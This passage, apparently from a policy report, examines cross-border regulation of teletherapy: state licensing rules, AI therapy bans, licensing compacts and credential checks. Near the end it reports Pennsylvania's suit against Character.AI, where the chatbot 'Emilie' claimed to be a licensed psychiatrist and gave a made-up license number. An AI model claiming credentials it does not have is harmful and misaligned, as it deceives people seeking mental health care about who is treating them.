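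It may also be harder for an injured client to sue a remote provider in the client's own state than for that state to prosecute the provider. In a civil case, the court must find that the defendant purposefully did business in the state, a test that does not apply to individuals in criminal cases. In *Prince v. Urban* (1996), a patient sued Illinois doctors over drugs they had prescribed through pharmacies near the patient's California home. The California Court of Appeal called the case close but decided it had no jurisdiction, partly because a doctor's services are personal and not aimed at a particular place. That reasoning would be harder to apply to weekly video sessions with someone in California.

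### Europe's opposite rule

Australia requires practitioners who treat patients there to register with its authorities, even if the practitioners are abroad, according to the law firm Hall & Wilcox in *Cross-border healthcare provided via telemedicine*. The European Union instead uses the provider's location. Under its *Directive 2011/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), telemedicine counts as taking place in the country "where the healthcare provider is established", so a German doctor who treats an Austrian patient by video works under German law.

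The EU's highest court applied this rule in a dispute over clear dental aligners. A German clinic sold them to patients in Austria and planned and supervised the treatment remotely. An Austrian dentist took each patient's medical history and scanned their jaw in person. The Austrian Dental Chamber asked a court to stop the dentist from taking part, because the German clinic had no Austrian license.

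In *Asunto C-115/24* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law of the provider's country governs telemedicine for everything the directive regulates, not just reimbursement. A provider who stays in their own country is not subject to the professional qualification rules of the patient's country. But only care given entirely at a distance counts as telemedicine. The scans in Austria remained under Austrian law even though they were part of the same course of treatment, regardless of which part was larger. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects the ruling to encourage more partnerships like the one in this case.

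The EU can apply the provider's law because its members have accepted duties toward one another's patients. The provider's country must give foreign patients a way to complain and seek a remedy, and must make sure that its providers carry liability insurance or something equivalent. Each country runs a contact point where patients can ask whether a provider has the right to practice, and regulators must share that information with one another on request through a common electronic system. The patient's country can still apply its usual conditions before it reimburses remote care.

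These duties give an Austrian patient somewhere to take a complaint about a German clinic, though a company could still settle wherever oversight is weakest. If American states applied the law of the provider's state without similar duties, the client in New Jersey would depend on whatever the Pennsylvania board chose to do for people outside Pennsylvania.

The European directive defines health care as services that health professionals provide, so it probably doesn't cover a therapy chatbot with no professional behind it. The chatbot might still count as an online service under the EU's e-commerce directive, which also makes the provider's country responsible for supervision.

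Applying the law of the provider's state to chatbots would make other states' bans on AI therapy largely ineffective. A company could set up in Utah, file a safety policy there and offer AI therapy to people in Illinois despite the Illinois ban. European countries at least agree that practicing medicine requires a qualification, whereas American states disagree on whether AI therapy should be sold at all.

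### Finding out where a user is

The Illinois act follows the client-location rule because it covers therapy offered to the public in Illinois, with no exception for companies based elsewhere. States are also applying older licensing laws this way. Lopopolo describes Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI, in which a state investigator posed as a patient and talked to a chatbot that called itself a psychiatrist in Pennsylvania.

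Hageseth had a questionnaire with an address on it. A chatbot company may know much less about its users, and none of the usual ways to locate them can reliably tell which US state they are in.

The simplest way to locate users is to ask for their address, or to use the billing address of those who pay. A billing address normally shows where someone lives, so a client from New Jersey who spends a week in New York would still be recorded as being in New Jersey. Users can also lie, and they have a reason to once they learn that choosing "Illinois" from a menu ends the conversation. An app that people can use for free without an account may have no address to check.

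A company can also estimate a user's location from their device's IP address. Databases match these addresses to places, but they identify the country much more reliably than the state, partly because a phone company may route a customer's traffic through equipment in another state. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through its own computers, so a user appears to be wherever those computers are. Many people use VPNs for reasons unrelated to therapy. Mistakes are especially likely near state borders, as in the suburbs of Chicago and St. Louis, which both extend across the Illinois line.

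App stores are even less useful. They generally assign each account to a country, so a company can use store settings to withdraw from the United States but not from Illinois alone. The assigned country also stays the same when the account's owner travels.

A phone's location reading is more precise, but the user has to allow it. Someone who wants to talk about an affair or a drinking problem may well refuse. If a company stored these readings, it would have a record of where people were when they sought help, so the location rule would create a privacy risk.

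Courts may have little sympathy for companies that say these problems can't be solved. The California Court of Appeal noted in 2007 that websites could filter content by the user's location, and warned that accepting technical excuses would remove the incentive to build better tools. It also cited a Kansas order that barred an online prescription business from supplying drugs to people in that state without a Kansas license. The business had to state in its advertisements that it would not deliver there. But that business needed a correct address to mail each package, while a chatbot can reply to someone without knowing where they are.

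### What companies did after Illinois acted

Newsday reported that by September 2025, a month after the Illinois act took effect, companies had responded in different ways. The maker of Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked it in Illinois. In a message to people there who downloaded the app, the company urged them to email their legislators and complained of "misguided legislation" that it said banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

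Earkick stayed in Illinois but changed its website's description of its chatbot from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Karin Andrea Stephan, the company's chief executive, called much of the Illinois law "very muddy". Her team had at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it after users wrote it in their reviews, because it helped people find the app in searches. Other companies changed nothing and waited for the law to become clearer.

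Of these responses, only blocking depends on knowing where users are. Earkick's new wording appeared on a website that people in every state can read, so the Illinois law probably changed how the company described its product to people in Ohio and Texas too. It is uncertain whether the new wording complies with the law, as it was for the hypothetical app relabeled "wellness support".

Ash's withdrawal is a cleaner way to comply, but it doesn't help the person who wanted to use the app. A therapist who can't hold a session in New York can refer the client to someone who can, or arrange to talk the following week. An app that stops working at the state line offers neither, unless the company builds in a referral.

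### A rule that costs software more

In principle, the client-location rule extends fairly easily to chatbots. Illinois has the same interest in protecting someone in Peoria whether the advice comes from a counselor in Colorado or a server in Virginia. The reasoning in *Hageseth* also fits a company that knows it has users in the state, although a company that tries to block users in Illinois and misses a few could argue that it neither intended nor expected to serve them.

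Compliance is much harder for the company than for a counselor. A counselor has perhaps a few dozen clients, can ask each one where they are, and can decline a session if the client is in a state where the counselor can't practice. A national chatbot might hold thousands of conversations at once with people the company has never identified. The company can ask users where they are, but it must then rely on their answers or build one of the checks described above. Otherwise it must meet the strictest state's rules everywhere.

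The harm from following one state's rule nationwide depends on the kind of rule. If Utah requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI, the company can show the same notice in all fifty states at almost no cost, and users elsewhere lose nothing. Following the Illinois rule nationwide would mean taking stand-alone AI therapy off the market in every state, so one legislature would in effect decide for the rest of the country. States that ban a product therefore have more reason to specify how companies should determine users' locations than states that require a notice.

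A state may also have trouble finding someone to pursue. In the Hageseth case, the website was outside the United States, and California prosecuted a doctor in Colorado. With a chatbot, there may be no doctor to prosecute. A state can sue a company based in California without much difficulty, but a ban may have little effect on a foreign developer with no American staff or assets.

Legislators could make the rule fairer to companies that try to obey it by specifying which location check is enough. For instance, a law might protect a company that asks users which state they are in at the start of each conversation and compares the answer with their network address. This check would still miss an Illinois resident who lies and uses a VPN, much as a counselor can't catch every client who lies about being at home. Without such a standard, the company has to guess whether that one user could cost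 it a $10,000 fine.

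## How therapists get permission to practice across state lines

Under the client-location rule, a therapist who treats someone in another state needs that state's permission. The ways to get it differ mainly in how much checking the receiving state does. It can review the therapist's degree, exam scores and disciplinary record all over again, or it can accept the home state's license and ask for little more. Since 2015 most states have joined interstate compacts (agreements that several states enact as law) that let them rely on one another's checks.

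### Routes without a compact

According to Triad (2026), a company that serves behavioral health professionals, a therapist not covered by a compact has three main options: a full second license, a telehealth registration or a temporary-practice exemption.

Therapists usually get a second license by endorsement, in which the new state's board accepts the existing license as part of its evidence and issues its own. The therapist applies, pays a fee, arranges for official records to be sent and may have to pass an exam on the new state's law. The therapist then has two licenses to renew, and each board can suspend or revoke the one it issued. This suits someone like the Philadelphia counselor described earlier, who lives near New Jersey and may have many clients there. Few therapists would do it for one client who has moved to Oregon. The plaintiffs in the New Jersey telemedicine case also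 complained about the fees.

Only a handful of states offer a telehealth registration. Registration doesn't test a therapist's training, but that matters less when the therapist already has a license, because another state has examined them and the receiving state mainly needs to know who is treating its residents. The Utah office that rejected a registry for life coaches was dealing with people nobody had examined.

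Temporary-practice exemptions are narrow. Where one exists, it can cover a client's business trip, but it won't support years of weekly sessions.

During the COVID-19 emergency, states also waived their own rules. Koumpias, Fleming and Lin (2024), in *Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers*, studied waivers of the requirements that a provider hold a license in the patient's state and already have a relationship with the patient. Waiving only the license requirement helped existing patients keep their psychiatrists. Waiving both also let people start treatment with someone new in another state.

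A waiver is the fastest route for a therapist because it requires no new credential. It is also the least secure, because the permission ends when the waiver does, even in the middle of treatment. A receiving state that requires no application may not know who is practicing there until someone complains.

### What the compacts issue

Four compacts cover the main mental health professions, but they don't all give the same kind of permission. PT Compact (2026), which runs a similar agreement for physical therapists, classifies them on that basis.

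| Compact | What the therapist receives | Members | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, for psychiatrists and other physicians | A full license from each state, issued faster | 45 jurisdictions, May 2026 | Operating since 2017 |
| PSYPACT, for psychologists | One authority to treat clients remotely in all member states | 43 jurisdictions, October 2025 | 14,672 active authorizations |
| Counseling | A separate privilege for each state | 40 states and the District of Columbia, October 2026 | 11 states issuing privileges, with 3,000 issued by the end of September |
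| Social work | One license valid in all member states | 35 states, September 2026 | No licenses issued |

The medical compact changes the least. It speeds up the application, but a psychiatrist treating patients in five states still needs five licenses. New Mexico became its 45th member jurisdiction in May 2026, according to Propelus' *Government Relations Update February 2026* (2026).

The other three compacts use mutual recognition, in which a state accepts another member's license instead of issuing its own. The American Telemedicine Association's *Psychology Interjurisdictional Compact* (2021) describes two ways to do this. A therapist can receive a single license valid in several states, or keep an ordinary license and add a "compact privilege" or "compact authorization". Social workers will get the single license, while psychologists and counselors use the second method.

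### How a psychologist qualifies under PSYPACT

PSYPACT, the Psychology Interjurisdictional Compact, has the longest record of the three. Each member enacts nearly the same text, and the West Virginia Code's *WV Code §30-21A* sets out the conditions in detail. A psychologist goes through four steps:

1. The home state, which must be a member, licenses the psychologist. The license has to be current, full and unrestricted.
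2. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards, the licensing boards' own membership organization, issues an E.Passport. This certificate shows that the psychologist meets a common standard for remote practice across state lines.
3. The PSYPACT Commission, a joint agency of the member states, grants an Authority to Practice Interjurisdictional Telepsychology. The psychologist must have no disciplinary or criminal record that violates the commission's rules. They must also attest that they are competent with the technology and know the law in both states, and sign a release that lets the commission check their credentials at the source.
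4. The psychologist contacts the client from the home state. The client may be in any other member state.

The receiving state has agreed in advance to accept anyone who completes these steps, so it doesn't review the application. A psychologist in Ohio can take a first client in Kansas without writing to the Kansas board.

To meet the educational standard, a doctoral program must include at least three academic years of full-time study, supervised practical training and a residency that follows the commission's rules. Psychologists must run the program, and it must have its own faculty and students. These details matter because the receiving state does not review the psychologist's transcript.

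A common standard can also exclude competent people. According to the Maryland Psychological Association's *PsyPact* (2026), the E.Passport originally required a degree from a program with American Psychological Association accreditation or a similar joint designation. This excluded some experienced psychologists who had graduated before their programs earned accreditation. The commission later made an exception for people who earned doctorates from regionally accredited programs before 1985 and have held a license continuously since.

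The fourth step also means that psychologists have to consider their own location before a session, as well as the client's. Suppose a psychologist has only a Pennsylvania license and spends a week in Florida. They can't use PSYPACT to hold a video session from there with a client in New Jersey, although all three states are members. If they also had a Florida license, Florida would become the home state for that session and they could hold it.

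PSYPACT also lets psychologists see clients in person in another member state for up to 30 days in a calendar year, if they have a separate certificate and a Temporary Authorization to Practice. The PSYPACT Commission's *Commission News* (2025) counted 840 of these authorizations in October 2025, compared with 14,672 for remote practice.

The commission also charges its member states an annual fee. The Alabama Board of Examiners in Psychology's *Notice of PSYPACT Proposed Rulemaking* describes a proposal to cap it at $6,000 per state. That is small compared with the cost of running a licensing board, so the fee alone is unlikely to stop a state from joining.

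### Whose rules apply during the session

The Maryland Psychological Association's *PSYPACT FAQs* (2026) states that a remote service under the compact takes place where the psychologist is. The receiving state still keeps most of the control it would have under the client-location rule, although this seems to reverse that rule.

A psychologist treating someone in Maryland must follow Maryland's laws on matters such as reporting child abuse, warning people in danger, keeping records and obtaining informed consent. The psychologist must also stay within the scope of practice of both the receiving state and the home state. If the receiving state lets psychologists prescribe drugs and the home state doesn't, the psychologist can't prescribe in either. Someone with clients in six states has to know six sets of safety rules, so the compact reduces the number of applications they file more than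 the number of rules they have to learn.

This division of work is sensible. Training takes years and is much the same in every state, so having each state check it again adds little. Rules on reporting abuse differ between states, however, and the local authorities who receive a report have to act on it.

### How states withdraw permission

The hardest problem for a state is stopping a therapist who treats patients there but has never entered it. California prosecuted Christian Hageseth, a Colorado psychiatrist, for a single online prescription, and the case took years. PSYPACT, an interstate compact for psychologists, gives licensing boards a much quicker way to stop a psychologist from practicing in their state.

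Suppose a psychologist in Pennsylvania starts a sexual relationship with a client in Ohio, and the client complains to the Ohio board. Ohio can subpoena the psychologist's records, and a Pennsylvania court will enforce the subpoena. Under its own due process law, Ohio can then revoke the psychologist's authority to treat people there, and it must promptly notify Pennsylvania and the commission.

Under the West Virginia Code, if any member state, including a receiving state such as Ohio, restricts a psychologist's practice, the psychologist's E.Passport must be revoked. Without it, the psychologist can't practice remotely in any other member state under the compact.

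Only Pennsylvania can take away the psychologist's Pennsylvania license; the client's state can't. But Pennsylvania must investigate the conduct as it would if the client lived in Pennsylvania, and it decides on discipline under its own law. This partly addresses the worry that a board in the provider's state would ignore harm to clients elsewhere. The psychologist also can't change home states during an investigation.

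A member state may let a psychologist enter an "alternative program" instead of disciplining them, and may keep the psychologist's participation private. The psychologist must stop all interstate practice under the compact during the program.

The system depends on a shared database. Member states report each psychologist's identifying details, license status, discipline and any denied license applications. They also report allegations before a case is over if, after a preliminary inquiry, the board thinks they would amount to more than a minor violation. If a psychologist seems to be an immediate threat to the public, the board can report that before hearing the psychologist's side. The database's administrator then alerts every member state. A state can withhold some of what it reports from the public, so boards may know things about a psychologist that clients can't find out.

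The automatic loss of the E.Passport is harsh. It applies when a state has "restricted, suspended or otherwise limited" any authority or license, so a psychologist who receives even a fairly mild restriction in a state where they have two clients could lose clients in ten others. This gives the strictest of the 43 boards a lot of influence over who keeps practicing. The argument for automatic loss is that the other states never examined the psychologist. They accepted a home license on the understanding that its holder had a clean record, and without this rule each state would have to hold its own hearing while treatment continued.

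Even this process applies only within the profession. A psychologist who loses all permission to practice can still call themselves a life coach, as some former Utah therapists appear to have done.

### Counselors apply one state at a time

The Counseling Compact (2026) offers counselors a separate privilege to practice in each state. Counselors must live in the state that licensed them and be able to diagnose and treat clients independently, so recent graduates still completing supervised hours can't apply. The home state loads the counselor's license record into a shared data system. The counselor then chooses a state, makes several legal attestations, pays that state's fee, and receives a privilege number almost immediately.

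Ohio charges $55 for a privilege. Each state sets its own fee, but at Ohio's price a counselor would pay $550 for privileges in all ten other participating states. Each privilege expires on the home license's expiration date at the time of purchase, even if the license is later renewed. A counselor who buys a privilege two weeks before renewing the license therefore has to buy it again, paying $110 instead of the $55 it would have cost after the renewal.

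Counselors have to fill in the application themselves. An employer or a platform like BetterHelp can't fill it in for thousands of contractors at once, even though it would benefit from offering each therapist to clients in more states. The rule slows companies down, but it leaves the counselor personally responsible for the attestations in the application.

Because of the residence requirement, a counselor who lives in Indiana and works entirely in Ohio under an Ohio license doesn't qualify through Ohio. PSYPACT's rules depend on where psychologists are licensed and where they are during the session, not on where they live.

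A social worker's home state will issue one multistate license, valid in every other member state without further application. According to the Association of Social Work Boards' *Social Work Licensure Compact* (2026), a receiving state that gets a complaint will be able to restrict the social worker's practice within its borders. It will also pass the complaint to the home state, which can restrict practice in all member states. A receiving state's decision therefore has less effect than under PSYPACT, at least until the home state acts.

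### Joining is faster than starting

The newer compacts are much less useful than their number of member states suggests. The first state enacted the counseling compact in 2021, and 40 had done so by July 2026, when Pennsylvania joined. But according to the Counseling Compact's *Missouri Now Live* (2026), it was not until October 19, 2026 that Missouri became the eleventh state to issue privileges to practice. Eight of the eleven had started since April.

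A counselor can use a privilege only if both the home state and the receiving state are participating. With eleven states participating, there are 110 combinations of home state and receiving state. If all 40 states and the District of Columbia took part, there would be 1,640, so counselors can use about 7% of the combinations that legislatures have approved. By July 9, when six states were participating, they had issued privileges to 1,852 counselors, according to NBCC's *Counseling Compact reaches operational milestone* (2026).

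Most of the delay is administrative. A state legislature can pass the compact in one session, but the state still has to adopt rules, set fees, train staff and convert its license records to the shared format. It also needs the FBI's authorization to run federal background checks, and a way to turn a privilege into an ordinary license when a counselor moves there permanently.

Social workers have waited longer than they expected for multistate licenses. In June 2025, the Association of Social Work Boards (ASWB) reported in *Social Work Licensure Compact on track for implementation timeline* (2025) that the compact's commission would begin offering them in 2026. That November, the commission had a data system but still hadn't worked out its fees, according to *Update on the Social Work Compact* (Groshong, 2025). In May 2026, the ASWB predicted a start within nine to twelve months, and the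 title of a September event, *Coming in Early 2027* (Klapperick, 2026), points to the same period.

Some states also changed the wording of the social work compact when they passed it. A compact is a contract, and its members have to enact materially the same terms, so New Mexico and South Carolina may need to amend their laws before they can take part.

This pace is fairly normal. PSYPACT and the counseling compact each took four years from first enactment to first operations. If social workers get licenses under their compact in early 2027, it will have taken about as long. The medical compact took only two years, perhaps because each state went on issuing its own ordinary licenses.

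### The states that stayed out

The PSYPACT Commission's October 2025 member list omitted nine states: Alaska, California, Hawaii, Iowa, Louisiana, Massachusetts, New Mexico, New York and Oregon. California and New York matter most because roughly one in six Americans lives there.

In the earlier example of a trip to New York, a Pennsylvania psychologist with PSYPACT authority could therefore treat the client at home in New Jersey but not in the New York hotel room. A counselor couldn't use a compact privilege there either, because New York isn't among the eleven states issuing them. Neither compact would cover sessions with the New Jersey student during the nine months of the year spent at college in New York.

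The California Legislature considered a bill to join PSYPACT in its 2023–2024 session, and the New York State Senate had one in 2025. A large state might hesitate to join because each member has one vote on the compact's commission, regardless of size. The Northern Mariana Islands, with one authorized psychologist, has the same vote as Texas, with 1,033. The commission's rules have the force of law in every member state unless a majority of the members' legislatures reject them. If California joined, it would have to follow rules it had voted against and accept psychologists it had not examined itself.

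Large states may also expect to gain less from joining the compact. The Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to the Psychology Interjurisdictional Compact* (2026) cites two reasons to join: a shortage of care on the smaller islands and in rural areas, and residents who return home and lose a therapist they have seen for years. California has rural shortages too, but it also has many psychologists, who might see the compact as a source of either clients or competition. This does not prove why California or New York decided as it did.

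Federal money now gives these states another reason to join. Inside Health Policy's 50-state review, *Where states stand joining five CMS-backed licensure compacts*, found that California, New York, Oregon and Alaska belonged to none of the five compacts that count toward part of the funding in a $25 billion rural health program. The amount at stake for each state is small, but Alaska committed in its application to pursuing the psychology and medical compacts, among others, according to CMS's *Rural Health Transformation 50 State Spotlights*. The incentive is probably weaker for New York, where a smaller share of people live in rural areas.

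### What the evidence covers

The number of telepsychology authorizations under PSYPACT has nearly stopped growing. The National Register's *Practicing Under PSYPACT* (2024) gave a count of 14,632 in November 2024. Eleven months later there were 14,672, only 40 more. Either most psychologists who want to practice across state lines already can, or about as many are letting their authorizations lapse as are getting new ones.

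These psychologists are concentrated in a few places. Pennsylvania, Illinois, Florida, Texas, New Jersey and Maryland account for about 45% of authorizations, while Wyoming and South Dakota have 16 each. This pattern would be consistent with the compact helping people in places with few psychologists reach those elsewhere, but the figures show only where psychologists are licensed. A psychologist in Pennsylvania may use the authority only for old clients who moved to Florida. The number of clients seen under the compact in Wyoming would be far more informative than the number of psychologists there.

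Koumpias and colleagues compared states that waived different requirements to estimate how the waivers related to the use of out-of-state remote mental health care by patients with a COVID-19 diagnosis. They used insurance claims from 2,037,977 people with commercial coverage, from January 2019 to December 2021. The data leave out anyone who paid for therapy without insurance, as many clients of online platforms do. People with a COVID-19 diagnosis may also have had unusual reasons to seek care remotely.

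*Expansion of Telehealth Availability for Mental Health Care After State-Level Policy Changes* examined four state policies between 2019 and 2022, including membership in PSYPACT and the medical compact, to test whether treatment facilities in states with these policies were more likely to offer telehealth. The reasoning was that clinicians have more reason to set up telehealth when they can reach patients in more states.

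This is a rather indirect test of a compact, because a clinic in Ohio that starts holding video sessions with people in Ohio counts as offering telehealth but needs no compact to do so. The period also includes the large, sudden shift to remote visits during the pandemic in 2020. PSYPACT began operating that year, so any effect it had is hard to separate from that shift.

Neither study measured the quality of care. More out-of-state visits would show that licensing rules had been keeping some people from therapists they wanted, but those visits could still be better or worse than local ones. The PSYPACT Commission is well placed to help compare them, and could start by publishing the number of complaints per thousand clients for interstate and in-state care by the same psychologists. One of its committees reviewed data on denied and revoked authorizations in August 2025, but the newsletter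 that mentions the review gives no numbers.

For now, the case for compacts depends more on reasoning than on results. A psychologist has the same training wherever the client lives, so a client in Kansas should be about as safe with a competent Ohio psychologist as a client in Ohio is. This argument is convincing for skill but weaker for emergencies, when the psychologist has to know which hospital or crisis team to call in a town they have never visited.

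### Why states can trust one another's licenses

Mutual recognition was possible because states had similar licensing requirements long before the compacts existed. All of them required psychologists to complete graduate study and supervised practice, so PSYPACT could set a shared standard without most members having to change their licensing laws much. Training for counselors and social workers is also fairly similar from state to state.

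Each profession also has common exams. Triad lists the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology for PSYPACT, two national counseling exams for the counseling compact, and the Association of Social Work Boards' exam for social workers. A passing score gives the Kansas board some evidence about an Ohio psychologist that doesn't depend on how careful the Ohio board is. The compacts add background checks and shared disciplinary records because an exam can't show how someone behaves alone with a client.

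All eight states with the AI therapy laws compared earlier belong to PSYPACT, as do most states. Illinois will therefore accept a psychologist from Utah whom its own board has never examined, but it will refuse a therapy chatbot from Utah regardless of its test results. The two states agree on how to train and test a psychologist but have no comparable standard for a chatbot, so a recognition agreement for software would have to start by creating one.

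The compacts also depend on each license belonging to one identifiable person. A psychologist's fingerprints, degree, exam score and any complaints all refer to the same person over time, so when Ohio restricts a psychologist, the other member states know whom to stop. A chatbot company can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the product's name, or sell the same model under several names. A shared database could record a complaint about a chatbot, but the states would first have to agree on which version the complaint was about and whether the version now used in Kansas is the same.

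## How credentials are checked and false ones caught

Interstate compacts let regulators in Kansas rely on Ohio's information about a psychologist. But a client in Kansas first needs good reason to believe that the person on the screen is that psychologist. Clients can rarely establish this alone, so they depend on checks by licensing boards and platforms, each of which catches some false credentials and misses others.

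### From the board's records to the person on the call

Primary-source verification means checking a credential with the body that issued it instead of relying on the holder's copy or word. Before hiring a counselor, a platform can ask the state board whether the license number exists, who holds it, whether it is current and whether the board has disciplined that person. It can also ask the university about the degree. This catches forged certificates, because a forger can't change the board's records. But an impostor who supplies a real counselor's name and license number can still pass, because the board will correctly confirm that the license is valid.

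Clients can do a simpler check themselves, since boards generally let the public search their license records online. They need the therapist's full name and have to know which state and which profession's board to search. A clean record may omit a complaint that the board is still investigating. Clients also have to think of checking, and a person in distress who has finally found a therapist may not want to, even if the therapist's website links to the board.

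One argument for having the platform check credentials is that it can verify a therapist once on behalf of everyone the therapist will treat, and it can learn how each board's records work. But the number of mistakes grows with the size of the platform. If a company the size of BetterHelp wrongly accepted one credential in a thousand, it would have about 25 unqualified people seeing clients. A platform that is short of therapists also has a reason to accept an uploaded copy of a credential without verifying it.

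Even a perfect check at hiring shows only the license's status on that day. If a platform rechecks licenses every January and a board suspends one of the platform's therapists in February, clients could keep seeing that therapist for eleven months unless the therapist or the board tells the company. Monthly checks would cut the delay to a few weeks. Other state boards learn of suspensions much faster through the compacts' shared databases, but those alerts don't automatically reach platforms or clients.

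All of these checks examine records, so the platform still has to know that the license holder is the person who logs in and talks to clients. A receptionist or colleague at a clinic would probably notice a stranger seeing the therapist's clients, but a password may be the only safeguard online.

### An impostor with a valid license behind her

At Brightside Health, a national online therapy company, a password did not ensure that the licensed therapist was the person conducting sessions. Peggy Randolph, a social worker licensed in Florida and Tennessee, worked there from January 2021 to February 2023. According to the state records described in KFF Health News' *Fake Therapist Fooled Hundreds Online Until She Died, State Records Say*, Randolph's wife, Tammy Heath-Randolph, conducted the online sessions in her place. Heath-Randolph had no license or training in counseling.

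Florida's investigators described a coordinated effort in which Randolph treated patients in person while her wife saw the Brightside patients. Randolph denied knowing that her wife was using her log-in. She did receive the pay for the sessions, according to her settlement with Tennessee.

Checking the license would not have exposed this, because both licenses were real. A client who searched the board's website would have found Randolph's name and a valid license. The deception ended only after Heath-Randolph died. On February 27, 2023, a patient learned through social media who had really been treating her, according to FOX 13's *Manatee County therapist loses license after letting spouse treat patients, investigation finds*.

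The number of people affected is uncertain. Tennessee's agreement refers to "hundreds of clients", and Florida's report quotes an internal Brightside investigation that found Heath-Randolph had been seeing all of Randolph's patients. Federal records show an unauthorized person had access to the information of 767 people, but some of them may never have had a session with Heath-Randolph. Brightside told KFF Health News that it couldn't give a number but had notified and refunded every patient who might have been affected.

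The sessions went on for up to two years without any patient's complaint exposing the impostor. Clients may be bad at judging whether a therapist is competent, which is the usual argument for licensing, or many of these patients may have found the conversations helpful. The public records don't show how the patients fared, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

Brightside fired Randolph and reported her to the state authorities. She gave up both licenses, and both health departments then dropped their investigations. A Florida spokesperson said that surrendering a license has the same effect as revocation. Surrender protects future clients equally well, but the investigations ended before the public could learn how one shared log-in had gone unnoticed for so long. Brightside has not published its own report.

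Platforms could make this fraud harder. A fingerprint or face scan at log-in would stop someone who had merely learned the password, but not a couple working together, since the license holder could log in and hand over the laptop. Platforms could also show each client a photo that the company took when it checked the therapist's identity. That would be harder to get around in a video session, where the client sees the therapist's face throughout, but it would not help with therapy by text message.

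Existing identity rules often focus on the client. CAMFT, the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, notes that California requires therapists to obtain the client's full name and present location at the start of every telehealth session. The rule doesn't require therapists to prove anything about themselves. The code words in the 1997 counseling standards wouldn't have caught an impostor therapist either. If the impostor conducted the first session, the code word would only confirm in later sessions that the same person had returned.

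### Pennsylvania's case against "Emilie"

A chatbot that claims a license is easier to catch than Heath-Randolph was, because there is no real license behind the claim. In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) complained about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio to the Federal Trade Commission and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. Texas and other states opened investigations into Character.AI over chatbots posing as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

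Pennsylvania went to court after its Department of State, which houses the licensing boards, set up a task force of 12 employees in February 2026 to look for chatbots posing as license holders. The department also opened a hotline and a complaint form for "Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot". It had received 18 complaints by May, White (2026) reported in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* for the news organization Spotlight PA.

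The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1 for the State Board of Medicine, describes how a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account with his government email address and created a character to represent himself. He searched for "psychiatry" and, from many results, picked a character called "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By April 17, users had interacted with it about 45,500 times.

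The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It said it had studied at Imperial College London, had practiced for seven years and was registered in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical license number.

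The board sued under the state's Medical Practice Act, which predates chatbots like this one. The act forbids anyone other than a medical doctor to practice medicine, claim to practice it, or present themselves as authorized to practice it, by title or otherwise. The board alleges that the company practiced medicine unlawfully through its chatbot, but its most specific arguments are about the chatbot's claimed credentials. It argues that using the title "psychiatrist" and giving a false license number were separate violations.

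As in the Hageseth case, the state can act against unlicensed practice without proving that "Emilie" gave bad advice or that anyone was injured. The petition asks the court to order Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, to cease and desist from the unlawful practice of medicine. It does not ask for a fine. The state announced in *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would restrain the company while the case continues.

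Under the act, such an order lasts "unless and until" the violator obtains a license. A person could end the order by getting licensed, but a software company can't qualify for a medical license, so for Character Technologies the order would be permanent.

### Who made the false claim

The hard part of the case is connecting the character's false claim to the company. The law firm Dechert describes "Emilie" as a character that a user created, and according to the complaint, Character.AI's users have made more than 18 million characters. But the petition names only Character Technologies, on the theory that the company broke the law by letting the character talk to the public while it claimed to be a licensed doctor.

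Pursuing the company makes sense because only the company can change how its model responds when a user asks for a license number. The user who made "Emilie" may have written only a name and a short description, in which case the language model invented the British degree and the license number during the conversation. Kindroid, a competing service, has explained that when a character has the role of a physician and a user asks for a license number, the model produces something plausible that fits the role, just as it would invent a patient history. It does not check the medical board's records.

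The service is also so large that pursuing characters one at a time is impractical. If each of the task force's 12 employees checked one character a minute and did nothing else, they would need more than 12 years to get through 18 million. The company can search its own service much faster. The investigator found "Emilie" with a one-word search.

Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit when Spotlight PA asked about it, but its spokesperson said the service already warned users that its characters are not real and "should be treated as fiction". This is a serious argument, since nobody thinks an actor who plays a surgeon on television is practicing medicine, and a description that includes "You are her patient" sounds like the start of a role-play.

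The argument is weaker once a user asks whether the license is real. A television viewer can't question the actor, but the investigator questioned "Emilie" directly, and the chatbot gave a made-up license number to make its claim believable. A user in that position has to weigh a general notice that everything is fiction against a specific assurance that the license is real. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she wasn't convinced such disclaimers get through to users. Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking users, after a conversation like the investigator's, whether they believed the doctor was licensed.

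### The company's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and the Commonwealth Court does not appear to have ruled on Pennsylvania's petition before then. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their police and regulatory powers. Pennsylvania can therefore argue that its case should go ahead.

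A sale could matter more than the pause. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) scheduled an auction for December 1 and a court hearing on the sale for December 3 and 4. Disney had already agreed to buy or license some of the assets unless someone made a better offer. Character.AI wants to sell its assets free of earlier claims, and it is uncertain whether an order against Character Technologies would bind a new owner running the same characters.

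Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court what conditions they would want any buyer to meet. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that these include removing characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. The states had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company before it filed. In their notice, they only reserve the right to object later, so the conditions are not yet binding.

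A psychologist can't sell a license to someone with a cleaner record, but a company can sell a chatbot that keeps the same name and characters and goes on generating false license numbers under its new owner.

### Spotlight PA repeats the test

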